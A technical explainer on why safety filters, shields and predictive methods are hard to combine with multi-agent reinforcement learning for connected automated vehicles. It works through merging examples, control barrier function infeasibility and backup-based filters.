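# Why existing safety methods are hard to integrate into multi-agent reinforcement learning for connected vehicles

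## Connected vehicles, multi-agent learning and the available safety methods

A connected automated vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Engineers can write rules by hand for how these vehicles merge, change lanes and cross junctions, but the rules become unwieldy when traffic is dense and every driver reacts to every other. Many researchers have therefore turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others experience. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns what a vehicle observes into an action.

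A policy of this kind may drive quickly and cooperatively but still occasionally cause a collision. Control engineers and computer scientists have methods for keeping a single learning agent within safe limits, but the safety guarantee often fails when one of these methods is applied to every vehicle and many vehicles act at once. Where the guarantee still holds, the method can be slow to compute or leave traffic barely moving.

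### A motorway on-ramp

In one lane of a motorway, car B is in front, a human driver H follows, and car C comes last. Car A is level with H on a ramp that is about to end. A, B and C are CAVs. A can merge ahead of H if B speeds up and H leaves the gap open, or behind H if C drops back. If nobody makes room, A stops at the end of the ramp and has to join fast traffic from a standstill.

The three connected cars exchange radio messages. Messages between vehicles are called V2V, and V2X also covers messages between a vehicle and anything else on or beside the road. *Safe Lane-changing in Connected Autonomous Vehicles using Safety Supervisors* (Lenka, 2022), a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, lists what these messages add to a car's own sensor data: other vehicles' accelerations, their faults, the manoeuvre commands they have received, and traffic beyond the line of sight. C can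 broadcast that it is about to brake before its speed visibly changes. H broadcasts nothing, so A has to guess from H's position and speed what H will do next. Traffic in which CAVs share the road with human drivers is called mixed traffic, and most real roads will carry it for a long time.

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, modelled on-ramp merging as a learning problem, and the Dublin group later adapted their version. At each time step, a CAV receives a table with one row for each of the five nearest vehicles within 150 metres. Each row contains a flag for whether a vehicle is present, and its position and speed along and across the road, relative to the observing CAV. In busy traffic, two CAVs a few lengths apart receive different tables, and neither table covers all the traffic.

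Each car then picks one of five actions: turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up or slow down. A conventional lower-level controller converts the choice into steering and throttle. The joint action is the combination of all the cars' choices at one time step. Cars A, B and C have 5³ = 125 possible joint actions, and ten cars have nearly ten million, so a safety method that inspects joint actions one by one quickly becomes impractical as cars are added.

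The joint action does not include H's choice, because none of the agents controls H. Chen and colleagues simulate the human drivers with two standard formulas, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes. Simulated drivers like these have fixed habits, so a policy that merges smoothly in front of them has not been tested with a driver who is looking at a phone.

### What the cars learn, and why their environment shifts

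Formally, the cars play a partially observable Markov game. At time t the traffic is in a state s. Car i receives a local observation oᵢ, its policy πᵢ gives each available action a probability, and the cars' joint action, together with whatever H does, moves the traffic to a new state s′. Each car then receives a reward. Learning adjusts the policies to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (at most 1) sets how much later rewards count. The policies are decentralised, so A's policy takes as input only A's own observations and the messages A has received.

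Chen and colleagues' reward is a weighted sum of four terms, r = Σ w_k·r_k, where k is collision (c), speed (s), headway (h) or merging (m) and each weight w_k is positive.

The collision term r_c is −1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term r_s rises from 0 at 10 metres per second to 1 at 30. The headway term r_h is log(d / (1.2v)), where d is the distance to the car ahead in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. It is zero when the gap is 1.2 seconds, which is 30 metres at 25 metres per second, and negative when the gap is shorter. The merging term r_m penalises lingering on the ramp. On a 100-metre ramp, it is about −0.08 at the halfway point and −1 at the end.

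Each car learns from the average of its own reward and its neighbours' rewards, so C can gain from letting A in. Chen and colleagues preferred this local average to a single reward for the whole fleet because with a shared reward it is hard to tell which car's action produced it.

Researchers usually train such policies in a simulator, where every car's data are available. This allows centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, an auxiliary network called a critic may use all the vehicles' observations and actions to estimate how good a situation is. On the road, each car acts on its own observations and messages, without the critic.

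Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is a common algorithm. It makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate, and clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one. In Chen and colleagues' version, all cars share one network, so the number of cars can change from moment to moment. Other versions add a centralised critic.

The critic is there because of a difficulty that a single learner does not face. Suppose that A learns on its own and treats B and C as part of the scenery. The chance that action a_A leads from s to s′ is then, from A's side,

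P_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_A, a_B, a_C) · π_B(a_B | o_B) · π_C(a_C | o_C)

with the sum running over all actions of B and C. The policies of B and C sit inside the formula. Early in training, C might drop back nine times out of ten when A speeds up, and A learns that speeding up works. Meanwhile C learns that holding its speed pays better, and soon it drops back only three times out of ten. A now sees the same observation, takes the same action, and fails seven times out of ten. Nothing about the road has changed. The technical name for this is nonstationarity, and Chen and colleagues name it as a weakness of independent learning.

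A centralised critic eases the problem during training because it takes all the cars' actions as inputs, and given those actions, the transition probability does not depend on the cars' changing policies. Sharing one network does not remove the shift, since every copy changes at the same time. The shift stops when training stops and all cars keep their policies fixed. It also matters for safety, because an estimate of an action's danger based on recorded driving holds for the policies that the other cars had when the driving was recorded.

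### Why a collision penalty guarantees nothing

Chen and colleagues set the collision weight w_c far above the other weights. That helps, but a crash can still be traded off against the other terms in the reward. In an invented example, w_c is 200, and forcing a way in ahead of H earns A one point more over the whole manoeuvre than waiting for C to drop back. Forcing a way in is then the better policy as long as it raises the chance of a crash by less than 1 in 200. With a weight of 20,000, the threshold becomes 1 in 20,000. No finite weight brings it to zero, and a very large weight creates another problem, because a car can avoid most crashes by hardly moving. Lenka's reward includes a term for steady speed to discourage this.

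All this assumes a policy that has learned its reward perfectly. Lenka and Bouroche (2023), in *Safe Lane-Changing in CAVs Using External Safety Supervisors*, point out that an agent has to try unsafe actions to learn that they are penalised. They count a method as safe only if no unsafe state ever occurs, during training or afterwards. That is a strict standard for work in a simulator, where a crash harms no one, but it is the right one for any car that keeps learning on the road. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, add that learned driving gets worse on road layouts missing from training and when a policy moves from simulation to real vehicles.

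Good test results do not prove that a policy is safe either. Lenka trained two CAVs among six simulated human drivers. From about the 350th training episode, the test episodes ran their full 20 seconds without a collision, and Lenka concluded that the agents could learn to change lanes safely. But each test consisted of only three episodes, so a policy that crashed in half of all episodes would have a one-in-eight chance of passing.

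### The safety methods on offer

Most safety methods check the policy's output without changing the policy itself. The policy's proposed action is called the nominal action, and Xu and colleagues classify the methods by what they do to it. Masking removes unverified actions from the available options before the policy chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a verified one. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

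Filters based on control barrier functions use projection. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the state that is nonnegative when the vehicle is safe, such as the distance from A to H minus a required clearance. The filter limits how fast this value may fall, so it starts reducing A's acceleration well before A reaches H.

Logic shields, a method from computer science, enforce safety rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "two cars never occupy the same cell". Software turns each rule into an automaton that blocks or replaces any action that would break it. The multi-agent shields that Chen and colleagues discuss had worked in two-player navigation games on a grid, a much simpler setting than a motorway.

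Predictive methods use a model to predict how the traffic will develop. They often rely on a backup policy, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking to a standstill along the route. The vehicle takes the nominal action only if it could still carry out the backup afterwards. Otherwise, it switches to the backup immediately.

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the model and the fixed manoeuvre with learned parts. As Lenka and Bouroche describe it, the designers first collect drives in which the agent broke the safety rules, either by staging them or by running a crude policy. They use these data to train a safety critic, which estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation later on. The ordinary task policy drives while that estimate stays low. When it rises too high, a separate recovery policy takes over until the agent is safe again. The designers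 therefore don't have to describe dangerous situations by hand, but the critic's estimates can be wrong, especially in situations unlike the recorded ones. In traffic with several learners, the recorded drives also become outdated, because C may no longer yield as it did when the designers collected them.

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of collisions per trip, below a limit. It shapes the policy during training but does not check actions at run time. Because the limit applies to an average, individual trips can still exceed it.

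Chen and colleagues built their own supervisor for the on-ramp. It ranks the vehicles by priority, predicts their movements several steps ahead and replaces actions that would lead to a collision. In their simulations it cut collisions considerably. According to Lenka and Bouroche, this was the first external safety technique for CAV lane changing. Because the supervisor depends on predictions of what neighbouring vehicles will do, it reduces the risk of a crash but can't rule one out.

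### The verdict of 2022

Lenka and Bouroche wrote their review for a conference in 2022, and it is the first systematic attempt to hold the general safety methods against this particular task. They took Chen and colleagues' learning design, adapted it from merging to lane changing, and drew up five requirements. A safety method should cope with many agents at once. It should allow for human drivers among the CAVs. It should work with discrete actions such as "move left". It should need no prior information about which states are unsafe, since the traffic changes too fast for anyone to list them. And it should need no ready-made recovery policy. They then examined four methods (cost limits were not among them):

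| Requirement | Logic shields | CBF filters | Predictive control | Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with many agents | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Allows for human drivers | not yet | not yet | not yet | not yet |
| Works with discrete actions | no | no | no | yes |
| Needs no prior information on unsafe states | no | yes | no | no |
| Needs no recovery policy | yes | yes | no | no |

Every column contains at least one failure. Lenka and Bouroche concluded that integrating any of the four safety methods into a MARL lane-changing system would require modifying either the learning design or the safety method.

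Their reasons differ by method. They argue that a temporal-logic rule is feasible for navigation on a grid but hard to write for lane changing. CBF filters need a model of how the traffic moves, and earlier studies had either assumed such a model or fitted one statistically, which may not work when human drivers are on the road. Predictive control needs to know both the rescue manoeuvre and the states from which no rescue is possible. The multi-agent version they examined also gave each agent its own policy, which they thought would not scale. They object to recovery RL because someone has to run the system without protection to collect the violations, which defeats the purpose. However, the unprotected drives can take place in a simulator, so this objection applies only to those who want safety during simulated training as well.

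The table's demand for discrete actions comes from the simulation library, which offered nothing else for this task; real cars steer and brake continuously. The "no" for shields in the same row is odd, because a shield is a finite automaton and Lenka's own dissertation describes it as reading and writing symbols from finite sets. The "yes" for CBF filters in the fourth row is generous. They don't require a list of every unsafe state, but someone still has to write down a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, which is itself prior information. All four methods fail in the row on human drivers because nobody had shown such a combination yet, which does not prove that one is impossible.

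Experimental evidence was also scarce. Lenka chose the CBF filter as the most promising candidate. It needs continuous actions, so Lenka rebuilt the simulation to let the policy set the steering angle and throttle directly. Learning then failed. The cars kept leaving their lanes, and rewards stayed strongly negative through all 1,000 episodes. More than a week of debugging did not help, so Lenka never tested the filter. The failure shows how much engineering the combination takes, but it is not evidence against CBF filters themselves.

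In the same period, Bouroche was also surveying the wider field with Bharathkumar Hegde. They first published an overview of lane-changing designs, *Design of AI-based lane changing modules in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2022). In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for safe lane changes by connected and autonomous vehicles*, Hegde and Bouroche (2024) define requirements for a safe controller and assess both learned controllers and safety methods against them. They stress that a vehicle has to perceive its surroundings, decide and act within very short time windows, a requirement that the table above does not include. They also call for MARL controllers with continuous control, whereas the 2022 review called for safety methods that accept discrete actions. Both works conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not safe enough for driving, and that combining it with a safety method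 remains a research problem.

### What has changed since

The conflict over discrete actions has a fairly simple solution. *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, a workshop paper by Hegde and Bouroche (October 2024), keeps the learned policy's five discrete choices and applies the CBF filter one level lower. A conventional controller turns "change to the left lane" into a continuous acceleration and steering rate, and the filter corrects those. With this design, Lenka would not have had to retrain the policy. The design assumes that all vehicles are CAVs and that radio links neither delay nor lose messages. Hegde and Bouroche left mixed traffic to later work. They have since combined barrier functions with fixed rules, in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025), and used a graph to record which CAVs interact, in *A Collaborative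 Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changes* (2026).

The lack of a recovery policy was less of an obstacle than the review suggested. Xu and colleagues use braking to a standstill along the planned route as the recovery policy, which every car can do without training. Whether braking is enough depends on what the cars behind do, and they assume that all CAVs cooperate and share their states and routes without delay.

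Human drivers remain the hardest problem in the table. The platoon controller in *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) estimates the unknown behaviour of surrounding vehicles and how uncertain that estimate is, and builds CBF constraints into the learned policy. This improved safety in simulation. However, a platoon is a line of vehicles following one another, and H at the on-ramp can surprise A in more ways than a driver in a line can.

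Xu and colleagues raise another objection to CBF filters, one that the 2022 review does not cover. Brakes and steering have limits, so when vehicles close in on each other quickly, there may be no action within those limits that satisfies the filter's condition.

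## How a filter for one car can run out of safe actions

Xu and colleagues point out that a filter can be left with no safe action to choose. This can happen with only one car and one obstacle, without heavy traffic or neighbouring cars that are also learning. Suppose car A drives at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour) towards a car that has stopped in its lane. A's policy keeps proposing to hold speed, perhaps because stopped cars usually moved off in time during training. A CBF filter sits between the policy and the brakes.

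### The filter step by step

Here the barrier function h is the distance in metres from A's front bumper to the stopped car, minus a small clearance. The filter limits how fast this safety margin may shrink from one time step to the next:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

The decay rate λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step, for example from 50 metres to 40, or from 5 metres to 4. A smaller λ makes the filter stricter. If h starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every step, h never becomes negative. Control engineers call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

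At each step, the policy proposes a nominal acceleration a_nom and a nominal steering rate ω_nom. The filter searches for the nearest pair (a, ω) that meets the condition:

minimise 0.1 · (a − a_nom)² + (ω − ω_nom)²
subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now), with a and ω within the car's limits

The weights, taken from Xu and colleagues, penalize a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration as much as a change of about 0.32 radians per second in steering rate. If the nominal action already meets the condition, the minimum is zero and the filter changes nothing. A problem with a squared objective and linear conditions is a quadratic program, which standard software solves very quickly. Designers usually replace nonlinear conditions with linear approximations.

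An acceleration command changes a car's speed first and its position only afterwards, so in a simulation with fixed time steps, it has no effect on where the car is one step later. Hegde and Bouroche's 2025 design avoids this lag by letting the filter choose a speed instead of an acceleration. Xu and colleagues compare the margin two steps ahead with the margin one step ahead. The worked figures below ignore the lag.

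### Beneath a policy that picks manoeuvres

In their 2022 review, Lenka and Bouroche object to using CBFs with discrete actions because the usual formulation contains derivatives, which make no sense when the only options are choices such as "move left" and "move right". The objection does not apply to a filter placed one level below the policy. Han and Miao had already built such a system in 2020, in *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy decides whether to keep or change lane, and a quadratic program adjusts the control inputs that carry out the decision. The condition also compares two values of h, so it contains no derivative.

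Han and Miao also use the program to check the manoeuvre. If no combination of acceleration and steering can carry out the chosen manoeuvre safely, their controller tries the other manoeuvres in order of their learned value. If none of them can be carried out safely, the car makes an emergency stop.

In Hegde and Bouroche's 2025 design, the policy chooses a manoeuvre five times a second and the filter corrects the resulting motion fifteen times a second. A quadratic program handles the speed, and a fixed rule handles lane changes. The car may steer into the next lane only while the condition holds for both the car ahead and the car behind in that lane. Otherwise, it steers back to the middle of its own lane. The required gap is the distance the car travels in half a second, plus a buffer. Without the buffer, an action that was safe at the old speed could leave the car too close after it speeds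 up, because the required gap grows with speed.

A conventional controller underneath the policy does not guarantee safety by itself. Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, let a learned policy set the target speed for a planner that brakes when the predicted time to a collision falls below a threshold. This cut the collision rate by 21% compared with the planner alone but did not eliminate collisions. The planner does not check whether braking will be enough to avoid a collision.

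### When the brakes are not enough

A CBF filter can have the same weakness. At 13.9 m/s, car A covers 1.39 metres in a 0.1-second time step. With λ = 0.2, A may hold its speed as long as a fifth of h is at least 1.39 metres, so the filter first requires braking when h falls to about 7 metres. If the brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s², A needs 13.9² / (2 · 6) ≈ 16 metres to stop, more than twice the distance left.

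At h = 7 metres, the filter still lets A continue at full speed, because the margin may shrink by 1.40 metres. One step later, h is 5.61 metres and may shrink by only 1.12. A would have to slow to 11.2 m/s within a tenth of a second, a deceleration of about 27 m/s², but its brakes can reduce its speed by only 0.6 m/s in that time. No action within the car's limits satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program is infeasible. Even with full braking from that point on, A hits the stopped car at about 11 m/s.

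A smaller λ makes the condition stricter and can keep the required braking within A's limit. When A follows the condition exactly, its speed shrinks by the fraction λ at every step, so it needs a deceleration of λ · v / Δt, where v is the speed and Δt the length of a step. At 13.9 m/s, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² is enough only if λ is at most 0.043. With λ = 0.04, A needs just under 5.6 m/s² and stops in time.

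But the filter now intervenes about 35 metres from the obstacle, more than twice the distance A needs to stop under full braking. A then takes nearly nine seconds to come within a metre of the obstacle, while full braking would stop it in 2.3 seconds.

No single λ suits all speeds, because the distance at which the filter intervenes grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. At 4 m/s the car needs 1.3 metres to stop, but the filter with λ = 0.04 starts to intervene at 10 metres. Hegde and Bouroche chose their decay rate by trial, using a binary search for a value that kept the cars safe and the corrections smooth. The result was 0.0325 for steps of a fifteenth of a second, which allows roughly the same shrinkage per second as the cautious value in this example.

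A car can sometimes avoid a crash even when the program is infeasible. At 4 m/s with λ = 0.2, the condition soon requires braking at 8 m/s², which is beyond what the brakes can deliver, although A still has room to stop. The proof of safety assumes that the condition holds at every step, so once it fails, the filter no longer guarantees that A will avoid a crash.

#### Why a better solver does not help

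When a general-purpose solver returns no answer, there may be no safe action, or the numerical method may have failed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a solution exists, for programs with one linear safety condition and separate limits on each input. It also gives an algorithm that finds the best solution within a fixed number of steps, so the computing time is predictable. However, the test applies only to the current moment. In the example, it would detect at 5.61 metres that no action is left, but it would give no warning at 10 metres, when A is already too close to stop.

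Another common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the program violate the safety condition in return for a large penalty. Hegde and Bouroche's filters include one, and so does the second version of Han and Miao's program. The safety condition can then never leave the program without an answer, but the answer may be unsafe. Han and Miao prove a weaker guarantee, that the margin h never falls below −Z/λ if the slack never exceeds Z. With λ = 0.2 and Z = 1 metre, that bound is −5 metres, which would put A's bumper well inside the other car. In the example, the slack grows from 0.2 metres at the first infeasible step to nearly a metre by the time the cars touch.

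Han and Miao's emergency stop has a related weakness. Their basic safety proof assumes that the program has a solution in every safe state, and the car makes an emergency stop when the program has none. At 5.61 metres, that stop is the same full braking that ends in a collision.

#### Why dense traffic makes it common

Vehicles get close to each other quickly more often on a busy ramp than on an empty road. Suppose A merges at 15 m/s in front of car C, which is traveling at 20 m/s. If λ = 0.2 and A holds its speed, the closing speed of 5 m/s can require C to brake at 10 m/s². C's margin also shrinks suddenly, because as soon as A enters the lane, the gap that matters to C drops from the distance to the human driver H to the much shorter distance to A.

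A car in traffic also has to meet several conditions at once. The gap ahead sets an upper limit on its speed, the gap behind may set a lower limit, and the two lane edges restrict its steering. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) describes how such conditions, together with actuator limits, can conflict and leave the program solvable in only part of the state space. It also shows how to certify in advance that the program stays solvable for linear systems, under certain assumptions. A steered car's motion is not linear, so the result does not apply directly.

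### Checking the whole stop

A filter can avoid this by looking further ahead than the next step. Xu and colleagues' filter simulates the backup manoeuvre, maximum braking along the planned route, from the current state and records the smallest margin during it as the backup value B. For A and the stopped car, B is h minus the braking distance of 16 metres. If B is at least zero, A can still stop in time. The certified set contains the states that are safe now and in which B is at least zero for every pair of cars and every lane edge.

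The filter then applies the old condition to the new quantity:

B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now)

To test a candidate action, the filter simulates taking that action for one step and then braking to a standstill. Xu and colleagues call the result a backup-horizon CBF. The length of the simulation depends on the car's speed. At 13.9 m/s, it covers 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. The filter now intervenes at a distance that depends on the braking distance. In the table, the filter with the whole-stop check uses λ = 0.5, which Xu and colleagues chose after tuning. The distances in the table are calculated for the stopped-car example.

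| A's speed | Brakes need | One-step filter, λ = 0.2, intervenes from | One-step filter, λ = 0.04, intervenes from | Whole-stop filter, λ = 0.5, intervenes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 m/s | 16 m | 7 m | 35 m | 19 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.3 m | 2 m | 10 m | 2.1 m |

This filter cannot run out of safe actions if B is at least zero at the start. Every car can begin its backup manoeuvre, braking, immediately. If they all do, the next state lies on the path that the filter has just simulated, and the rest of the manoeuvre follows the rest of that path. Nothing changes once the cars have stopped, so the smallest margin from the next state onward cannot be lower than B(now), and the condition holds. Braking is therefore always allowed. If the cars take another allowed action instead, the next B is still at least zero, so the same argument applies at the next step.

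This property is called recursive feasibility, meaning that a filter that finds a safe action now will also find one at every later step. The argument assumes only the braking and steering that each car actually has. It also resolves the conflict between conditions, because the backup manoeuvre satisfies them all at once.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) achieves lasting safety by a similar argument without a barrier function. In a braking-based version, the filter draws many random control sequences that end with the car at a standstill. If at least one is safe after the nominal action, the car takes that action and the filter stores the best sequence. If none is, the car carries out the first command of the previously stored sequence and the filter keeps the rest in reserve. The simulated horizon has to be longer than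 the car's stopping time. Unlucky sampling can cause an unnecessary intervention but not an unsafe action, because a tested sequence is always stored.

Checking one fixed manoeuvre is cautious because it rejects states in which a car could stay safe only by swerving. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes exactly which states a car cannot recover from, would give the least restrictive filter, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Xu and colleagues rule it out for traffic because their model has five state variables per car, or fifty for ten cars.

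### Replacing an action or adjusting it

Model predictive shielding, an older method, makes the same check. When an action fails, the shield applies the backup, whereas the backup-horizon filter looks for the closest action that passes. With λ = 1, both methods accept the same actions.

Suppose A is 17.6 metres from the stopped car and its policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s². After one such step, A could no longer stop in time. A shield responds with full braking at 6 m/s². A filter with λ = 1 instead lowers the acceleration to just under 0.5 m/s², which still leaves room to stop, and then brakes over the next steps. Both responses are safe, but passengers would notice the shield's sudden switch from accelerating to full braking, and a policy that often proposes slightly unsafe actions would cause it repeatedly.

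The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) says that a multi-agent version of predictive shielding guarantees safety for any learned policy, but that its centralised design cannot scale to very large numbers of agents. Lenka and Bouroche objected instead that such methods need a recovery policy and some knowledge of which states are unsafe. Braking along the route serves as the recovery policy, and simulating the stop as the car drives shows which states are unsafe, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

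### Ten unsafe policies in sixty runs

Xu and colleagues compared these filters in simulation. They used ten policies from early in training, because policies at that stage drive fast and collide often. Five had trained on a map of a real roundabout in Aachen, and five on a map of an intersection there without traffic lights. Each policy drove on both maps from three random starts, for one simulated minute each time, for a total of 60 runs per filter. There were 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. All filters received nominal actions in the same way and used the same solver and fallback to braking. Xu and colleagues tuned each filter's decay rate separately, so a badly chosen λ is unlikely to explain the differences.

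A collision in this test is any contact with another vehicle or a lane boundary, and contact between two vehicles counts twice. A fallback is one car switching to its backup at one time step. The last column shows the number of cars that reached their exit.

| Filter | Vehicle and road shapes | Collisions per km | Fallbacks per 1,000 car-steps | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
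| One step | simplified lane limits | 1.22 | – | 0.75 |
| One step | exact | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |
| One step | cars as disks | 0.47 | – | 1.04 |
| One step | smoothed distances | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| One step | exact distances between convex shapes | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup CBF with fixed horizon | exact | 0 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Predictive shielding | exact | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-horizon CBF | cars as capsules | 0 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
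| Backup-horizon CBF | exact | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

All five one-step filters had collisions, from 0.25 to 1.22 per kilometre, while the backup-based filters had none. Most collisions were with lane boundaries, so these rates overstate how often cars hit each other. Under the filter that used exact distances between convex shapes, however, most were between vehicles. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the quadratic program was infeasible. Infeasibility was common, since these filters needed slack in 18 to 59% of all steps.

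The filters in the table differ in several ways, so Xu and colleagues also changed their own filter one part at a time. When they kept the exact shapes but looked only one step ahead, collisions rose from 0 to 0.61 per kilometre. When they kept the full look-ahead but replaced each rectangular car with a slightly larger capsule (a rectangle with rounded ends), there were still no collisions, but fallbacks roughly doubled from 3.3 to 6.9. The look-ahead therefore accounts for the difference in safety, while exact shapes reduce fallbacks. This fits the result that some one-step filters with cruder shapes did better than the one with exact shapes. A disk around a car takes up more room than the car, which may have made the disk filter act earlier.

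The choice of λ also mattered much less with the backup-horizon filter, which had no collisions at values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Only 0.1 slowed traffic noticeably, to 1.02 arrivals per second.

Predictive shielding avoided collisions just as well but fell back to braking about twenty times as often. At 65.7 fallbacks per 1,000 car-steps, each car switched to full braking about every 1.5 seconds on average, compared with about every 30 seconds at the other method's rate of 3.3. Almost as many cars still reached their exits under shielding, so the abrupt switching caused little delay in this test.

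The backup CBF with a fixed horizon had no collisions either, but in 14 of its 60 runs the cars left the certified set. Outside that set, the planned braking would violate a required margin, so the guarantee no longer holds. One known weakness is that the filter divides each pair's condition equally between the two cars, which is not exact over a finite time step.

Sixty one-minute runs with 12 or 16 cars add up to 14 hours of driving, far too little for zero collisions to establish a low accident rate by statistics alone. The simulator also moved the cars with the same equations that the filter used to predict them. Under those conditions, the proof predicts zero collisions for a correctly programmed filter, so the result confirms that the program matches the proof. The test is more informative about the filter's speed and its effect on traffic. The filter took 12.6 milliseconds per step,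 well within the 100 available, and did not bring traffic to a halt.

Part of the program's reliability comes from a final check. The exact problem is not a quadratic program, because distances between turning rectangles are not linear in the controls. The filter therefore solves an approximation that allows slack, then tests the resulting action against the exact conditions without slack. If the action fails, the filter corrects the approximation and tries again, up to three times. If no action passes, the car brakes. Unlike Han and Miao's emergency stop, this fallback is safe, because an earlier step has already established that there is room to stop.

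### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds for a car that moves exactly as the model's equations predict. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², A needs 24 metres to stop from 13.9 m/s, but a filter set for 6 m/s² leaves only 16. A designer can enter the lower value, but then the cars also keep larger gaps on dry roads. The guarantee also covers only the moments when the controller runs, ten times a second. A car at 13.9 m/s travels 1.39 metres between these moments, while the required clearance is 10 centimetres between vehicles and 2 centimetres from the lane edge. Clearances this small are fine in a simulator with exact positions but would leave little room for measurement errors on the road.

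The cars must also start inside the certified set. The filter cannot help a car that is already too close to stop, and any car that joins later must arrive in a state from which all cars can still stop safely. On a motorway, a person or system would have to check this where cars enter.

Finally, the proof depends on the cooperation and delay-free messages that Xu and colleagues assume, because each car has to predict how its neighbours would brake. At the on-ramp, A and C can certify a gap between them because each can rely on the other to brake along its announced route, but neither can rely on the human driver H to do the same. If H changes lane while A is braking, the filter's check no longer holds, and A may again have no safe action left.

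## Why a joint safety rule is hard to divide among vehicles

Two cars reach a narrow crossing at the same moment from different roads, and each can go or wait. They crash if both go, but the other three joint actions are safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this situation to show why a safety rule for a group is hard to turn into separate rules for its members.

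Suppose a designer gives each car its own list of permitted actions, and each car picks from its list without knowing what the other will pick. If both lists contain "go", both cars may go, so only one list can contain it. If car 1 can choose freely and car 2 must wait, the cars are safe, but they lose the safe joint action in which car 1 waits and car 2 goes. No pair of lists allows exactly the three safe combinations. If the designer favours neither car and permits only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, both cars must always wait.

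If each car has its own list of allowed actions, the cars can jointly take any combination in the Cartesian product of those lists. The safe joint actions form such a product only if the safety of one car's action does not depend on what the others do, and on a busy road it usually does. For example, ten cars at a junction with room for one have eleven safe joint actions, since either all wait or exactly one goes. Separate lists can allow at most two of these without also allowing an unsafe one, because only one car can be given the choice to go and the other nine must wait.

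The loss from dividing the rule matters less if each car's list of permitted actions changes with the traffic. A traffic light also divides the rule into separate permissions, but it gives each road the green in turn. The loss matters more when the car with permission is still far away, or when the cars cannot determine which of them has it.

### From a rule to a table of allowed actions

A logic shield for a whole group starts as one central table of safe joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes itself as the first work to give multi-agent learning this kind of safety guarantee. It explains the construction with two agents in a corridor of six cells, blue on the left and orange on the right. Each can move left, move right or stay.

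The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic. In the corridor, the rule forbids the agents from sharing a cell and, when they are adjacent, from taking a joint action that would make them collide, such as blue staying while orange moves left. The designer also supplies an abstract model that includes only what is relevant to the rule. For the corridor, this is the distance between the agents and how each joint action changes it.

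Software turns the rule and the model into finite automata and combines them into a safety game between the environment and the agents. The agents lose if they reach a forbidden state. To find the states from which the agents can always avoid losing, the software starts with all states that obey the rule. It removes every state in which no joint action is certain to keep the agents inside the remaining set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. It then produces a table that lists, for each remaining state, the joint actions that keep the agents inside the set.

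Repeating the removal step lets the shield exclude states that lead to a crash several steps later. For example, suppose a car moves as many cells per time step as its speed and can change its speed by one per step. At speed 2 with no free cell in front of it, the car can only slow to 1, and it crashes, so the first round removes that state. At speed 3 with two free cells, the car can slow to 2, but it then uses up both cells and reaches the state just removed, so the second round removes this state too. With three free cells the car can stop in time, and the state remains. Xu and colleagues' filter makes a similar check by simulating a full stop during the drive. The safety game makes the check before the drive, for every state of the model, and covers every possible manoeuvre, not just braking.

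While the agents learn or drive, the shield checks whether their joint action is in the table. If it isn't, the shield substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible. In the corridor, the shield keeps orange in place and gives orange a small penalty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) calls such replacement post-shielding and masking pre-shielding.

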